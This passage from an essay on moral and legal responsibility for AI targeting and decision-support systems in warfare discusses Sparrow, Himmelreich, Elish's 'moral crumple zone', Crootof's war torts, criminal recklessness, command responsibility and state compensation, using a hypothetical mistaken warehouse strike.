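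For targeting software, this premise applies only to makers who tested carefully and disclosed what they found. A supplier can freeze a model before delivery and test each update, so learning during use is a design choice. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings. Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are responsible, and adds that if they disclose a weakness, responsibility passes to whoever deploys the system anyway.

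The commander is harder to rule out. Sparrow concedes that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. He thinks a truly autonomous weapon is different, since it chooses its own targets and its orders do not determine what it does. He concludes that it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for those choices.

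Himmelreich replies that the officer does control something relevant. He defines control over an outcome by two conditions:

- if the commander gives a certain order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

An officer who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a valley controls whether people there face the risk of being bombed by it. The officer does not control whether the drone bombs a particular truck, because in a slightly different situation it might bomb another. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. Being unable to control which captive dies does not excuse the killer.

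The comparison supports holding the officer answerable, but it does not establish that the officer is to blame, because the killer wanted someone to die, while the officer may have had good reasons to accept a small risk. Himmelreich's reply also applies only to commanders who could have chosen not to use the system, so it may not cover a junior officer whose headquarters requires its use.

Other critics reject the argument as a whole. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, finds it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If its outputs follow from what people built into it, those people made the decisions. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A defence minister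 could do this, and families would then have someone to question. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. A court, for example, would not let an innocent volunteer serve a murderer's sentence.

### Machines as moral agents

The argument's remaining premise is that the machine is not responsible either. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that software can be a moral agent without a mind, feelings or free will. On their account, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without an outside prompt and can change the rules it follows, and it is a moral agent if its actions can also do good or evil. Targeting software that keeps learning might meet these conditions.

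Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which in their sense can apply to software, from responsibility, which requires more. They do not claim that an artificial agent deserves blame. If a program causes harm, they recommend modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This is sensible advice for a force whose model mistakes shelters for ammunition stores. But engineers treat faulty machinery in much the same way, and these remedies do not identify who owes the victims' families an explanation.

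Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with companies and states, which we treat as agents with their own aims even though they are not human beings. We hold a company responsible for an oil spill, for example, even when no single employee made the crucial mistake. List argues that an AI system could in principle meet similar conditions for responsibility, such as being able to make judgements about right and wrong and to control what it does.

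The comparison shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human being. But a company consists of people who can understand an accusation and change course because of it. It also has money to pay compensation and a reputation to lose, while the warehouse software has none of these. Himmelreich draws a different conclusion from the comparison. He thinks some groups and machines may be what he calls "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs and act but cannot be responsible.

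Sparrow objects that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could restrict a robot's movements or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way we found morally compelling. His test is whether we would feel we had seriously wronged the robot if we later learned it was innocent. He thinks machines will probably never pass. If one did, there would be no point in sending it to war in place of soldiers, because we would have to care about its death as we care about theirs.

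Punishment can have other purposes, such as deterring future offenders. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the idea that there could be reasons to punish a machine. However, if the aim is to change how software behaves, retraining does so directly, and the threat of punishment adds nothing. Sparrow's argument shows that blaming today's systems would achieve nothing for the victims. It does not prove that no machine could ever deserve blame, because a person can be blameworthy even when nobody is able to punish them.

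Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers explains why he still sees a problem. A child with a rifle makes choices that the commander does not fully control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow fears that machines will be in the same position. The comparison also suggests an answer that he resists. Most people would blame the adult who armed the child, and more severely because the child could not be responsible.

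Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the moral standing of machines a distraction. He thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement. An officer who tells an inquiry that "the system selected the target" benefits from any uncertainty about whether software can be to blame.

### When a person decides on a machine's advice

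Most of the literature on the responsibility gap is about machines that act by themselves. A decision support system leaves the decision to a person, which ought to close the gap. Matthias considers this solution in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer in images of tissue samples. A human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software was designed for places that have no expert. He argues that the machines would be unnecessary if an expert could supervise every one of them.

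That is too strong, because an expert with a good tool can handle more cases than one without it. But armed forces can use experts to close the gap only if they assign enough of them to check the software's recommendations.

Sparrow also saw that computer advice raises a version of the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and displays moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot has seconds to fire. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong.

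Under Himmelreich's definition of control, the commander, unlike the officer who sent a drone to patrol a valley, controls whether this particular building is bombed. The warehouse is hit if the commander approves the strike and spared if the commander refuses. But the commander did not know who was inside. With decision support, the dispute is therefore mainly about knowledge, as long as the commander is really able to refuse.

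Himmelreich thinks a commander can fairly easily meet a knowledge condition for responsibility, since anyone can foresee that a targeting system will sometimes be wrong. He adds that standards should rise with the stakes and that forces will test systems and tell commanders how often the systems fail. Such knowledge is enough to make the commander answerable for taking the risk. But an officer can know that some recommendations are wrong without knowing which ones, so this knowledge alone does not make the officer blameworthy for approving a particular wrong recommendation.

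Commanders have long relied on reports they could not check themselves. If an intelligence officer wrongly reports that a warehouse holds shells, the officer bears part of the responsibility. If software makes the same mistake, it cannot bear that share, so we have to ask whether other people should.

People who act together can each be responsible for what they do. If three people rob a bank together, all three are guilty, even though none of them did everything. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that no single actor can definitively be responsible for an autonomous weapon's decisions because the machine, developers and operators share them, but that does not follow. The law also has long experience with people who cause harm through others, as the philosopher John Danaher points out in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility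 Gap*.

In the warehouse case, the software's share of the responsibility may fall on the engineer who tested the model only on rural images, the officer who set the nomination threshold at 0.80, and whoever left the aid agency's list of shelters out of the database. Each may be responsible for their own failure. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, approaches the problem through collective moral responsibility and the design of institutions. He would ban weapons that act without any human in or on the loop, but thinks some systems with a human in the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

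Shared responsibility becomes difficult when everybody has done a reasonable job. Suppose four teams handle a nomination in turn, and each introduces an unnoticed error in 2 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, the chance that a nomination contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 8 per cent

Each team can truthfully report that it met a 2 per cent error standard, yet one nomination in 13 is wrong. No team is to blame for that total, but whoever designed the process or had the authority to change it should have calculated the combined error rate.

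A case in which nobody is responsible is also different from one in which nobody can find out who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Good records can help with that, but they cannot make anyone culpable if everyone acted reasonably.

### The moral crumple zone

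Sharing responsibility in theory does not stop people from blaming whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the technology rather than the operator.

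One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that took heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Staff had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup system could not supply water. No indicator in the control room showed this mistake.

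The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Amid many alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Early news reports blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she also considers the people who had shaped their choices. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and directed workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Designers had built a control room that hid information the operators needed. A presidential commission recognised such systemic problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

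Elish applies the idea to the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people, and to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the Uber's wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges.

If an officer who approves targets gets ninety seconds, a two-line summary and a confidence score, the officer is recorded as approving the strike, but others made most of the choices that led to it. Small Wars Journal calls this "accountability by default". It argues that holding the final operator solely responsible ignores whether that person had the time or information to contest the recommendation.

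The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. It doesn't cover an operator who had half an hour to review a strike and spent it on the phone, or a general who could have hired more reviewers. An inquiry should ask what each person could realistically have done differently. It should also examine senior commanders, because a force can blame a captain too much and a general too little for the same strike. Filler's warning about commanders who give up their judgement is therefore compatible with Elish's warning about operators who take unfair blame.

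### Criminal intent and the error rate

Criminal courts ask narrower questions than philosophers do. The law professor Crootof writes in *War torts* (2016) that a war crime generally requires someone to act wilfully, meaning with intent or, for some crimes, recklessly. People act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting wilfully, and that nobody should then be criminally liable.

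Her point also applies to advice. The commander believed the warehouse held shells and so did not intend to attack civilians. Whether the commander was reckless depends largely on what he or she knew about the software. Suppose that in towns with many displaced people, one in five of its nominations of ammunition stores is wrong. The table compares four versions of the case.

| What the commander knew and did | Moral judgement | Criminal liability |
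|---|---|---|
| Knew the error rate, had time to check and did not | Blameworthy | Possible where recklessness is enough |
| Knew the error rate, checked other evidence carefully and found no sign of civilians | Answerable, probably not blameworthy | Unlikely |
| Did not know, having asked for test results and received false ones | Answerable; blame shifts to whoever falsified them | Very unlikely |
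| Did not know, having refused a briefing on the test results | Blameworthy for not knowing | Possible if prosecutors can prove that the commander suspected the problem |

In the first version, a one-in-five chance that the nomination is wrong adds eight expected deaths to the collateral damage estimate, assuming that every wrong nomination would kill forty people. Ten minutes of drone video might have removed most of that risk. A court that treats recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict a commander who knew this and did not check.

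The case would be harder to win at the International Criminal Court. Its statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which its judges have interpreted as close to certainty that the harm will follow. A commander who believed the warehouse was four times as likely to hold shells as civilians was not close to certain of killing civilians, so the court could acquit the commander even if the conduct was appalling.

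No fixed error rate makes relying on a system reckless. Human sources are sometimes wrong too, and a commander under fire may have to act on a report from a source that is right four times in five. Relying on a system with a 2 per cent error rate could be reckless if nobody bothered to make a quick check that would have caught the error, while a 20 per cent rate might be acceptable if the only alternative was to let a battery keep shelling a town.

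The numbers also create a puzzle over many strikes. If each recommendation has a probability *e* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* strikes hits a wrong target is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 2 per cent, the chance that at least one strike hits the wrong people is about 87 per cent for 100 strikes and almost 100 per cent for 1,000. The commander can be practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong people while reasonably believing that each one is probably right. Criminal law mostly examines one attack at a time, so near-certainty about the campaign does not prove that the commander knew a particular strike would hit the wrong people. Himmelreich's account deals with this more easily, because under it the commander is answerable for imposing the risk.

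In the third version, an honest commander has a strong defence because the decision relied on falsified results, and the person who falsified them deserves most of the blame. If nobody falsified anything and the testers never thought of displaced families, there may be negligence but no war crime. A state could make negligent reliance on software a crime under its own law. That would punish some careless officers, but it could also send the nearest captain to prison for a failure that began with the testers, the outcome Elish fears.

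Tracing theories, which trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, apply to the fourth version. The commander could not have known the error rate when approving the strike, but only because the commander had earlier refused a briefing to avoid learning it. If that refusal were a complete defence, the law would reward officers for knowing as little as possible about their systems.

### Command responsibility

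"Command responsibility" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. In the broad sense, commanders answer for everything their units do, and Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation to that effect. The Cove uses the phrase similarly, describing commanders as exercising command responsibility for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed". In the narrow sense, used in criminal law, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them.

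Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine of command responsibility cannot cover a fully autonomous weapon, because a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires and so commits no crime that its commander could have failed to prevent. *Why command responsibility may not be a solution* (2023) examines whether a commander can have effective control over a subordinate that is not human.

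The same reasoning means that a commander cannot be liable under this doctrine for the "crime" of a decision support system. But a commander can be liable for the crimes of subordinates who use the system. Suppose a brigade commander learns that officers are approving nominations after 20 seconds, although they know that one in five is wrong. If their recklessness amounts to a war crime and the commander does nothing, the doctrine could apply to the commander.

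In this case, the known error rate is evidence that the officers were reckless and that their superior should have realised this. If nobody had known the rate, the officers' mistake would probably have been an honest one, which is not a crime, so their superior would have had no crime to prevent or punish.

Command responsibility therefore works best against a superior who tolerates bad review by subordinates, and poorly against one who organised the review so badly that every subordinate made an innocent mistake. The second superior may deserve the most blame, but prosecutors would have to show that he or she personally acted with intent or recklessness.

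### State liability without fault

If no individual is criminally liable, the families might still have a claim against the state or the supplier. Rethinking SLIC notes that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, does not require the same proof of a guilty mind as criminal law. Neither does the law of state responsibility. Suing the supplier could be difficult, since American courts often protect military contractors that followed government specifications.

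States are already responsible for violations by their armed forces, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that UN work on autonomous weapons has reaffirmed this principle for AI. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and honestly believed that the warehouse held shells, the strike could be lawful even though it killed forty people. International law would then give the families no right to compensation.

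Crootof proposes making states pay for "war torts". In her 2016 article, she defined these as serious violations of the law of armed conflict and argued for strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. *War Torts* presents this as an addition to criminal law. Courts would still punish people who acted intentionally or recklessly, while states would pay for harm caused by weapons that are effective but inherently unpredictable.

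That version would help in some cases, but it was designed for autonomous weapons. A state could reply that a person had approved the strike on the warehouse, and the families would again have to argue about how much the software had contributed. The al-Rawi case shows how hard that can be to establish.

*War Torts* (Crootof 2022), a later article with the same main title, goes further. It notes that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, whatever weapon caused it, and proposes a way to close that gap. The proposal suits decision support much better because the families would have to show that the strike killed their relatives, but not that an algorithm chose the target or that an officer was careless.

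Liability without fault would also place the cost on the party best able to prevent the harm. A captain cannot retrain the model or hire more reviewers, but a government can. It has a financial reason to do so only if the payments are large enough. Suppose better review costs $1 million and prevents ten civilian deaths each year. If the state pays $50,000 for each death, the review saves it only $500,000 a year. If it pays $200,000, the review saves it $2 million.

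A government might make low payments and continue as before. If payments were high, an enemy could place weapons among civilians partly to increase the attacker's bill. A scheme could reduce the attacker's share when the defender deliberately put civilians in danger, but the parties would then have to argue about fault again. States could also refuse to join or claim immunity in foreign courts, and those that expect to carry out the most strikes have the strongest reason to do so.

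Compensation would not replace criminal trials. A payment from the treasury would not punish a commander who ignored a warning that families were in the warehouse. It also might not tell relatives who made the decision and why, which Sparrow thinks they are owed. A government could even prefer to pay because it would then avoid explaining itself, so a compensation scheme should also require an account of the decision.
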